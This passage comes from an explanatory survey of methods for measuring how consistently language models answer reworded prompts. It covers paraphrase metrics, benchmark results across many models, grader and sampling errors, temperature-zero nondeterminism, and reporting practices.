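"Paris" and "The capital is Paris" give the same answer in different words, so testers usually reduce each answer to a label before comparing. For maths problems, a program can extract the final number and treat 0.25 and 1/4 as equal. For factual questions, another language model can grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Multiple-choice answers need no interpretation. Alkaeed and colleagues took whichever letter from A to E the model gave the highest probability as its next token.

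The choice of labels affects the result. If the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", two different wrong answers count as agreement. With these labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a question from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, received different labels 13 percent of the time. The figure was 35 percent when the numerical answers themselves were compared.

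Comparing the raw text of answers can count differences in format as inconsistency. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, found that a small model rarely answered arithmetic problems consistently, but they noted that its answers varied in format, so some of the measured inconsistency may have come from formatting.

### Metrics for a paraphrase set

Suppose a model answers four questions in five wordings each, and a grader labels every answer right (R) or wrong (W).

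| Question | Original | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | R | R | R | R | R |
| 2 | R | W | R | W | W | W |
| 3 | W | R | R | R | W | R |
| 4 | W | W | W | W | W | W |

These are the main metrics and their values for this model:

| Metric | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of questions answered correctly in the original wording | 50% |
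| Average accuracy | Share of wordings answered correctly, averaged over questions | 50% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Share of questions whose most common label is "right" | 50% |
| Strict accuracy | Share of questions answered correctly in every wording | 25% |
| Any-wording accuracy | Share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording | 75% |
| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose original label differs from the majority label | 50% |
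| Sets with more than one label | Share of questions whose wordings do not all get the same label | 50% |
| Mode agreement | Share of wordings with the most common label, averaged over questions | 80% |
| Flip rate | Share of reworded questions whose label differs from the original's | 37.5% |

Original, average and majority-vote accuracy are all 50 percent, so a tester who reported only these would see no effect of wording. Rewording changes the model's answer to question 2 from right to wrong and its answer to question 3 from wrong to right. These changes cancel out in the accuracy figures, but the mismatch rate counts both.

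With only two labels, any-wording accuracy minus strict accuracy equals the share of sets with more than one label, here 75 − 25 = 50 percent, because a question that counts towards any-wording accuracy but not strict accuracy must have at least one right answer and one wrong one. This equality is useful for checking published results.

Flouro and Chadwick call mode agreement "Paraphrase Consistency". For k wordings with answers a₁, …, aₖ, it is

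PC@k = (number of wordings that get the most common answer) / k.

The lowest value of mode agreement is 1/k, where k is the number of wordings, so 20 percent for five wordings means that no two answers agree. All five answers to question 4 are wrong. Its mode agreement is 100 percent if the tester counts all wrong answers as the same, but 20 percent if the tester compares the answers themselves and all five differ.

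Mode agreement can rise while the answers get worse. Flouro and Chadwick used ten different wordings to ask a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which planet is the largest. Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and mode agreement was 20 percent. A compressed version of the model reached 60 percent because it answered "the sun" six times.

### Results for 13 models

*Same Question, Different Answers* tested four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini), Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, and six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The four benchmarks were TruthfulQA, GSM8K, MATH-500 and SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. These are some of the results on TruthfulQA, in percent:

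| Model | Original | Average | Majority vote | Strict | Any wording | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3 | 51.0 | 52.7 | 29.8 | 69.0 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 40.2 | 72.2 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 28.8 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 47.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 7.0 | 37.4 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 44.1 | 75.5 | 13.7 |

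Across all models and benchmarks, average accuracy differed from original accuracy by at most 7.3 points, and usually by less than 5, while the mismatch rate reached 23 percent. For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, original and majority-vote accuracy were both 16.9 percent, but the majority label differed from the original label for 23.1 percent of questions. For about half of these questions, the label changed between right and not right, in equal numbers each way. For the rest, it changed between a wrong answer and no attempt, which does not affect accuracy.

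The changes in both directions are also relevant to benchmark contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions during training. If a model had simply memorized the original wordings, rewording should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. But on the reworded TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 missed 5.8 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly and correctly answered 13.5 percent of the others, and these changes roughly cancelled out. On GSM8K, by contrast, average accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, which could be due to memorization, faulty paraphrases or both.

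There is some evidence that the test included faulty paraphrases. The researchers repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 had also approved, and concluded that their findings still held. They did for weaker models such as Llama 3 8B, whose mismatch rate fell only from 13.7 to 13.1 percent. But the rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1 mini, so a third to a half of these two models' apparent inconsistency may have come from faulty paraphrases.

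The paper's figures for strict accuracy on GSM8K also conflict. It gives both 70.0 and 87.2 percent for GPT-4.1, and its other figures imply that either 15.1 or 26.5 percent of sets are mixed, meaning that they have more than one label. By definition, the share of mixed sets equals any-wording accuracy, which is 96.5 percent, minus strict accuracy. Only 70.0 percent strict accuracy and 26.5 percent mixed sets fit. The same calculation for Qwen3 0.6B gives about 65 percent mixed sets, but the paper reports a maximum of 47.6 percent.

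The researchers interpret any-wording accuracy as "latent" knowledge, which the model has but does not always retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess a free-text answer by chance. This is convincing when a question has thousands of plausible answers, but less so when the model can narrow them down to a few, such as neighbouring years. Each added wording then gives the model another guess, which can raise any-wording accuracy but cannot lower it.

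They also tried to recover this knowledge by asking models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but some mostly guessed more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent of questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19 to 15 percent.

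### Scale and reasoning

The six Qwen3 models allow a comparison within one family. They can also work through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before answering. These are their mismatch rates, in percent, without and with reasoning:

| Parameters | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA, reasoning | GSM8K | GSM8K, reasoning | SimpleQA | SimpleQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 21.9 | 20.0 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 28.4 |
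| 1.7 billion | 23.1 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 21.8 | 13.7 |
| 4 billion | 19.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 20.3 | 18.8 |
| 8 billion | 15.7 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 |
| 14 billion | 11.7 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| 32 billion | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |

On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, larger models were generally more consistent, and reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at every size. Reasoning also raised the 32-billion-parameter model's strict accuracy on TruthfulQA from 44.1 to 69.8 percent. The comparison isn't exact because the results with reasoning cover fewer questions (275 instead of 388 for this model).

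*Same Question, Different Answers* concludes that reasoning improves consistency on average, but on SimpleQA it raised the mismatch rate for four of the six models. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out an answer but cannot supply a fact it never learned. None of the Qwen3 models answered more than 5 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, so most of the changes there were between a wrong answer and no attempt. The smallest model had a low mismatch rate without reasoning because it declined to answer about 90 percent of the questions.

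All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. The trends with size and reasoning suggest that current frontier models are more consistent than these on maths problems, but given the SimpleQA results, the same may not be true for obscure facts.

### Medical questions

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including general models and models with extra medical training. They used 100 questions from DiagnosisQA and 100 from MedQA, which has questions styled after US medical licensing exams. They reworded only the question and kept the answer options in the same order.

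The average flip rate ranged from 7 to 16 percent on DiagnosisQA and from 7 to 17 percent on MedQA. For 15 to 37 percent of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct. This share, called "worst-case instability", equals any-wording accuracy minus strict accuracy.

A low worst-case instability can mean that a model is rarely right. The metric does not count a change from one wrong answer to another, and a model with few right answers has few that can become wrong. Qwen2.5 1.5B had the lowest worst-case instability on MedQA, 15 percent, but answered only 29 percent of the original questions correctly. The most accurate model on MedQA, a medical version of Qwen3 8B, had the highest instability, 37 percent.

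Rewording how the question is asked was among the most disruptive changes. Translating clinical terms into everyday language also changed many answers, especially on MedQA. This matters if patients use the system, since they are more likely to say "heart attack" than "myocardial infarction". Spelling out abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice generally changed fewer answers. Medical training did not reliably help, and most differences between a medical model and its general counterpart were small and not statistically significant.

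The models' confidence was a poor indicator of their stability. Models that often flipped their answers did not necessarily show large changes in confidence, and some models were confident despite low accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 3B had an average confidence of 90 percent on MedQA but an accuracy of 40 percent.

The main experiment compressed the models' weights to a 4-bit format to save memory, which also affected the results. At 16-bit precision, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate on DiagnosisQA fell from 7 to 3 percent, and its worst-case instability fell from 20 to 12 percent. Alkaeed and colleagues describe the overall effect of compression as small, but for this model it was as large as many of the differences between models. Testers should therefore measure the version that people will use.

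### Probabilities and prompt formats

The metrics above register a change only when the label changes. POSIX, a sensitivity index that Chatterjee and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the model's probabilities instead. It takes the answer that the model gives to one wording and compares how probable that exact answer is under this wording and under another. The index averages the differences over all ordered pairs of wordings:

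POSIX = average of |ln P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − ln P(yⱼ | xⱼ)| / Lⱼ,

where yⱼ is the answer to wording xⱼ and Lⱼ is the number of tokens in that answer.

For example, suppose a model answers "Paris" to two wordings of a question, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and "Paris" is a single token. The flip rate is 0, but the index is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the index can detect a drop in the answer's probability before the answer itself changes. According to *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025), Chatterjee's group wanted a measure that distinguishes a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one whose wrong answer depends on the wording. The spread of accuracy across wordings cannot distinguish them, because both models have an accuracy of 0 on every wording.

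The index has two practical drawbacks. It requires the probability of a given answer, which providers of commercial models often do not provide. It also compares exact texts, so a model that answers "Paris" to one wording and "It is Paris" to another can have a high value even though both answers mean the same thing.

Earlier work focused on prompt format. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which varies details such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation between parts of the prompt without changing the question. It reports the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across formats. They found differences of up to 76 percentage points, which showed that a single benchmark score could depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. The models were from 2023 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. A small spread does not prove that answers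 are stable, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones, as they can when a tester blurs or shifts images.

### The effect of one added word

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, made a smaller change. They added a single word to the end of each question, either a polite word such as "please", an irrelevant word such as "banana", or an insult. They tested seven models on 900 questions and allowed only one token for the answer. These are the accuracies of three of the models, in percent:

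| Model | No added word | Polite word | Irrelevant word | Strong profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

Irrelevant words lowered the accuracy of all seven models, although the drop for Llama 3.2 1B was not statistically significant. In six of the seven, they lowered accuracy more than mild insults did. Stronger insults lowered accuracy more than milder ones in four models. These results suggest that unexpected words themselves lower accuracy, whatever their tone.

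When Shimgekar and colleagues let the models answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The one-token limit is artificial, particularly for GSM8K, because a model that must answer immediately cannot work through the problem. The large drops are therefore stronger evidence about forced short answers, such as those in automated multiple-choice tests, than about ordinary conversations. The study also compares accuracies, so it does not show how many individual answers changed.

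They then looked for an explanation of the lost accuracy by tracing which internal features contributed to answers in three small models. On ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions, the features that varied most from one added word to another became more active, and steadier features generally became less active. But these changes were very small compared with the variation between features, so they explain little of the loss.

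### Training a model to be consistent

A developer can also train a model to give the same answer to every wording of a prompt. Flip-Flop Consistency, a method by Hejabi and colleagues, does this without using correct answers. The model classifies each example using several prompt formats. If more than half of the formats produce the same label, the method treats that label as correct and trains the model to give it for every format. If no label has a majority, the method skips the example.

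During training, the method also averages the output probabilities of the formats that give the majority label with the most confidence, then moves the outputs for the remaining formats towards this average. Swarm distillation, an earlier method, used the average over all formats, including those with a different or uncertain answer.

Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 classification datasets with 4 to 15 formats each. The method raised agreement between formats by an average of 11.6 points, while swarm distillation lowered it by 0.4. It also raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by 8.9 points. Training on the majority labels alone raised the score by 8.4 points, so most of the improvement came from that simpler part of the method. The gains usually carried over to other data. In 80 tests of a model trained on one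 dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 and the F1 score rose in 74.

This works because the majority answer is more often right than the answers it replaces. The method cannot detect when the majority is wrong. Applied perfectly to the four questions above, it would make every answer to questions 1 and 3 right and every answer to questions 2 and 4 wrong. The mismatch rate would fall from 50 percent to 0 and strict accuracy would rise from 25 to 50 percent, but average accuracy would stay at 50 percent. The model would also get the original wording of question 2 wrong, which it had previously answered correctly. A developer who trains a model to improve a consistency metric therefore needs to check accuracy separately.

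### Refusals

The same metrics apply to refusals if the labels are "answers" and "refuses". *Same Question, Different Answers* provides some related evidence, because its graders recorded when a model did not attempt a question. GPT-4o declined 55.8 percent of SimpleQA questions in their original wording and 63.6 percent of the paraphrases. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 54.4 to 65.1 percent. These models were mostly saying that they did not know, so the figures may not apply to safety refusals. In the experiment with added words, fewer than 2.2 percent of responses were refusals for any model and dataset, even after insults.

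A model that refuses nearly everything looks very consistent. Qwen2.5 7B had a mismatch rate of 1.8 percent on SimpleQA, the lowest of the 13 models, but it declined 97 percent of the questions and answered 0.4 percent correctly. A tester should therefore use one set of requests that the model ought to answer and another that it ought to refuse.

The average refusal rate on harmful requests can be misleading. Suppose a tester writes ten wordings of each of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 95 percent of the 1,000 prompts. The 50 failures could all come from five requests or be spread over 50, so the share of requests with at least one failure could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent. This share matters more than the average if a user can try again with different words.

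Checking the paraphrases is also harder than for factual questions. The right response to a request for medical or security information may depend on why someone asks, unlike the date of a battle. A rewording that mentions a profession or sounds threatening can therefore justify a different response. The tester has to check whether the two versions warrant the same response, as well as whether they request the same information.

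### Models as graders

To test the consistency of a language model that grades answers, a tester can reword an answer without changing its content and check whether the grade stays the same. If the model chooses the better of two answers, the tester can swap their order and check whether it still chooses the same one. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, its choice depended on position.

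Agreement between several graders measures something closer to churn than to a flip rate. *Same Question, Different Answers* used four models as graders and accepted a label only if at least three agreed, including both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini. This reduces the effect of one grader's mistakes, but all four can react the same way to an answer's style. The graders were also among the 13 models tested, so they sometimes graded their own answers. GPT-4.1 mini had also written and checked the paraphrases, which might have made them easier for it to understand.

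Mistakes by a grader can make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in all nine wordings, and the grader wrongly marks 2 percent of correct answers as incorrect. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the nine grades is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent. Across many such questions, average accuracy would fall by about 2 points and strict accuracy by about 17. Measuring strict accuracy therefore requires a much more reliable grader than measuring average accuracy does.

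### Agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. To test its consistency, a tester rewords the instructions, resets the files and accounts to their starting state, and compares what the agent does.

The tester has to decide what should stay the same between runs. Two runs can book the right flight using different commands, so comparing full action sequences would count harmless differences as failures. Comparing only the flight booking would miss an agent that books the right flight in both runs but cancels an unrelated booking in one of them. A reasonable compromise is to compare the final state of everything the agent could change and to record any action it was not supposed to take.

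Small inconsistencies can add up over a long task. If a rewording has a 2 percent chance of changing an agent's decision at each step, and the steps are independent, at least one decision will change in about a third of 20-step tasks. Flouro and Chadwick warn that one reworded prompt could trigger a series of failures. Their warning is plausible, but they tested only single answers from a small model, not agents. A capable agent may also notice and correct a mistake, in which case the calculation overstates the problem.

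An agent's results also vary between runs with identical instructions, because of randomness in the model or changes in websites and other outside systems. If an agent completes a task 80 percent of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all five of five runs is only 33 percent. A tester who worded the instructions differently for each run might blame the wording for all the failures. Also running the original instructions five times would show how much the results vary without rewording.

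## Errors in measuring consistency

Random variation between runs, faulty paraphrases and grading mistakes all add flips to a model's measured flip rate. For a model that rarely changes its answer, these can outnumber the flips caused by changes to the input. Errors also come from comparing figures that depend on the size of the perturbation set or the mix of labels.

### Variation between identical runs

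Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, however the prompt is worded. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who runs the original once and a paraphrase once will therefore measure a flip rate of 18 percent, although the wording has no effect.

The remedy is to run each wording several times and use the disagreement between identical runs as a baseline. If the model answers A with probability p under one wording and q under another, runs of the two wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Runs of the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two baselines from the disagreement between wordings leaves (p − q)². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the two wordings disagree 26 percent of the time and the average baseline is 25 percent, so the change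 in wording adds 1 percentage point. A tester who repeated only the first wording would use a baseline of 18 percent and attribute 8 points to the change.

The baseline varies greatly between tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests vision-language models that score a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. Scores from ten identical calls on each of 300 examples had an average standard deviation of 0.09. The average across paraphrases of the instruction was 0.52, so most of the variation in this test came from the wording.

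Outputs on open-ended tasks can vary much more. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and asked it to list the main themes, ten times for each of three questions. On average, 76.5 percent of the themes in two runs had no counterpart in the other run. For an agent that looked up stored categories instead of inventing new ones, the figure was 10.4 percent. A program matched themes by comparing embeddings of their names, so some mismatches may be the same theme under different names, but the agent remained more stable under stricter and looser matching.

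Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used repeated runs to test whether random variation could explain differences between models' answers. They altered 100 patient descriptions, for example by swapping the patient's gender or making the language more colourful, and collected ten answers to each original and ten to each altered version. They then pooled the 20 answers for each patient, shuffled them into two groups of ten, and repeated the shuffle 10,000 times. For 14 of 24 combinations of alteration, task and model, the original and altered groups differed more than almost all the shuffled groups, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

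But only two of those 14 also had a significantly larger effect than a neutral paraphrase that changed a similar amount of text. The two tests use different statistics, which may account for part of the drop. Still, repeated runs can show only that changing the prompt matters. A tester also needs a paraphrase baseline to attribute the effect to a particular change, such as the patient's gender. In another experiment, swapping the gender changed 14.9 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to medical exam questions, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1 percent. The difference was not statistically significant.

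### Why zero temperature is not enough

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so identical prompts should produce identical answers. Flouro and Chadwick write that setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise "entirely", and *Same Question, Different Answers* relies on the same assumption.

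In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so fewer than 8 percent of pairs of runs matched exactly.

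Rounding can make a model respond differently to the same prompt. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor groups and orders its additions. The model's scores for each token therefore change slightly with the number of other users. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

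The effect is probably small for short answers. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". An early difference can grow more over a long chain of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size at temperature zero. Accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, varied by up to 9 percent, according to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

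Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the low-level programs so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The rewritten programs can still give different results on different types of processor. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 reduces the variation but uses more memory.

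Only someone who controls the server can use these remedies. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested its four OpenAI models through the company's interface, so some of their apparent sensitivity to wording may have come from changes in server load. Repeating the original prompts at temperature zero would show how much of it did.

### The number of perturbations

Strict accuracy and other worst-case figures are comparable only between sets with the same number of rewordings. If each rewording independently has a 5 percent chance of changing the answer, the expected flip rate is 5 percent for a set of any size. But the share of sets with at least one flip is 23 percent for sets of five (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64 percent for sets of twenty. If the model answers every original wording correctly and each flip makes the answer wrong, its strict accuracy is 77 percent with five rewordings and 36 percent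 with twenty.

Set size can also change by accident. When *Same Question, Different Answers* added a requirement that GPT-5.4 mini approve each maths paraphrase, the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.4 to 4.4. If each wording had a 5 percent chance of a flip, the smaller sets alone would lower the share of sets with a flip from about 35 to 20 percent. A tester could easily mistake this drop for an effect of better paraphrases.

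The simplest remedy is to use the same number of wordings for every question and model. If the sets already differ, a tester can calculate strict accuracy for a smaller common size. For a question with n wordings, of which the model answers c correctly, the chance that k randomly chosen wordings are all correct is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A question with nine correct answers out of ten counts as 0 towards strict accuracy at size ten but as ½ at size five. Estimating the result for a larger set is riskier. It requires an assumption about how flips cluster, and the image tests with GPT-4o showed that treating them as independent can greatly overestimate the number of affected items.

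### Faulty paraphrases

If 4 percent of paraphrases change the meaning of the question, and these errors are independent, then 18 percent of sets of five paraphrases contain at least one error, and 56 percent of sets of twenty do. A model that correctly answers every question as written could then have a strict accuracy of only 82 percent with sets of five, because the grader compares its answers with the answers to the original questions.

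This error matters most for strong models such as GPT-4.1 mini, whose mismatch rate on GSM8K roughly halved when GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase. Having fewer paraphrases is unlikely to explain the drop, because a check by GPT-5.4 mini left even fewer but lowered the rate only to 2.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for GPT-5. The GPT-5 check did not lower the rate for Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model.

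Stricter checking raised agreement with human annotators on GSM8K to about 97.7 percent. If every remaining disagreement were a faulty paraphrase, about 15 percent of sets of seven paraphrases would still contain at least one. Strict filters can also discard valid but unusual wordings, which may be the ones models find hardest.

A human check of the paraphrases is therefore still useful. For strict accuracy, a person needs to check only the sets the model failed, because removing a faulty paraphrase from a set the model passed still leaves a pass. The flip rate also counts paraphrases that caused no flip, so the tester should check a random sample of those too.

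### Grading mistakes

Suppose a grader labels answers as correct or incorrect and independently gets 2 percent of them wrong. It will give different labels to 3.9 percent of pairs that deserve the same one (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). A true flip rate of 5 percent would be measured as about 8.5 percent.

Rigid scoring rules can do far more damage. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one scoring method chose the option that the model considered most likely, without reading a written response. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the full responses, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also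 gives a range of 17 points for this second method, which is impossible with 12 templates and such a small standard deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

The problem also occurs outside multiple-choice tests, but fixed rules can work well. On a set of maths problems, a program that simplified expressions before comparing them gave about as little variation as a language model grader.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of scoring, but their human grading supports the weaker conclusion that better scoring removes most of the variation in average accuracy. Many individual answers still change between right and wrong. Annotators graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For ARC-Challenge, 86 percent of questions had the same grade under every template. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions,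 only 52 percent did.

A tester can reduce grading errors by reusing a grade whenever two answers have identical text. People should also regrade random samples of both the pairs that flipped and the pairs that did not. Checking only the flips would find false flips but miss real ones hidden by grading errors.

### Agreement by chance

If a model answers "yes" 90 percent of the time, two completely unrelated sets of answers will agree on 82 percent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). An agreement rate of 90 percent is then less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

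κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here is its value when 90 percent of answers agree:

| Labels | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally common labels | 25% | 0.87 |
| Two equally common labels | 50% | 0.80 |
| Two labels, split 90 to 10 | 82% | 0.44 |

Kappa becomes unstable when one label is very rare. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" for 99 percent of patients on one of their tasks, so small changes had little chance of flipping an answer. Suppose a model answers "no" to one of 100 questions and "yes" to the rest. If every answer stays the same after rewording, kappa is 1. If the single "no" becomes "yes", agreement is still 99 percent, but kappa drops to 0. If the model always answers "yes", kappa is undefined. Comparing the model's probabilities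 is more informative in such cases.

Kappa also depends on the choice of questions. Hua and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two answers per question, for the human grades. It was 0.79 for both SimpleQA and the maths problems, although the share of questions with the same grade under every template was 88 percent for SimpleQA and only 68 percent for maths. For all six benchmarks together, kappa was 0.81, higher than for any one of them. This is probably because combining easy and hard benchmarks made the numbers of right and wrong answers more equal, which lowered the agreement expected by chance. A tester should therefore report the raw agreement and the share of each label alongside kappa.

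### Small and clustered samples

A flip rate of 5 percent on 200 independent items has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 8 percent. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small percentages, runs from 2.7 to 9.0 percent. Even with no flips in 200 items, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent.

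Adding questions reduces sampling error more than adding paraphrases does. If a tester writes five paraphrases of each of 200 questions and treats the 1,000 results as independent, the confidence interval shrinks to ±1.4 points. That is too narrow, because paraphrases of the same question tend to succeed or fail together when the question is near the limit of the model's knowledge. All five are also compared with the same answer to the original question, so if that answer is unusual, all five can count as flips.

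Statisticians approximate this effect by dividing the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 results are equivalent to about 333 independent ones, and the interval is ±2.3 points. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 200.

A bootstrap avoids estimating ρ. A program draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all the paraphrases of each question together. It then recalculates the flip rate and repeats the process, usually at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Yang and colleagues resample whole cases, keeping each original with both of its altered versions, which also makes the comparison between the two kinds of change more precise.

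Ten repeated runs of one prompt form 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so one odd run affects a fifth of the comparisons. Bagal and colleagues therefore calculate their intervals by resampling or leaving out whole runs.

### Consistent but wrong

A model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect consistency score, so testers often count flips only on questions that the model originally answered correctly, or report strict accuracy. Neither measure is enough alone. Consider imaginary models that each answer 100 yes-or-no questions in five wordings, where "yes" is correct for half of the questions. Model A is always right on 60 questions and always wrong on the other 40. Model B is also always right on 60, but it gets one of the five wordings wrong on each of the other 40, with the mistakes spread evenly over the wordings.

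| Model | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy | Flip rate | Flip rate after a correct original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 92% | 60% | 16% | 8.7% |

Counting flips only when the original answer was correct does not detect a model that always says "yes", because it never changes its answer on the questions it gets right by luck. Strict accuracy identifies this model, but it gives A and B the same score even though B is right far more often.

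Testing paraphrases of only the questions a model originally answered correctly also makes rewording look more harmful than it is. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has an even chance of being right on the other 40, whatever the wording. It will answer about 80 originals correctly, 20 of them by luck. When the questions are paraphrased, it will get about ten of those 20 wrong, so its accuracy on the selected questions falls from 100 to 87.5 percent. It will also correctly answer about ten of the 20 questions it originally missed, so its accuracy on all 100 questions remains 80 percent. Reporting changes in both directions shows that the gains offset the losses.

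Models also differ in which original questions they answer correctly. A weak model may be right only on easy questions, where its answers are stable, so its flip rate on questions it originally answered correctly can be lower than a stronger model's. A fairer comparison uses only the questions that both models originally answered correctly, though it leaves out the harder questions that only the stronger model could answer.

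### What to report

A consistency result should come with at least the following information:

- the model version, the temperature and other settings, and whether the tester controlled the server
- how the tester made and checked the perturbations, and the estimated share that change the right answer
- the number of items and the number of perturbations per item
- what each answer is compared with, such as the original answer, another run or the majority answer
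- the possible labels, how common each one is, and the grader's error rate on a sample checked by people
- the number of refusals and unusable answers, and how the tester counted them
- the disagreement between repeated runs of identical prompts
- average accuracy, strict accuracy, and the number of changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right
- a 95 percent interval that treats all perturbations of one item as a single cluster.

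## Uses in explanation, fairness and technical standards

Researchers also apply these measurements to explanations of a model's predictions and to decisions about people. In both cases, a constant output gets a perfect score, and the result depends on who chooses how to measure the distance between inputs. European law requires some AI systems to be robust but does not specify which measurement to use.

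### The stability of explanations

A feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each input feature, such as a pixel or a person's income, a number for how much it contributed. This list of numbers, e(x), depends on the input x, so the explanation method has a Lipschitz constant separate from the model's.

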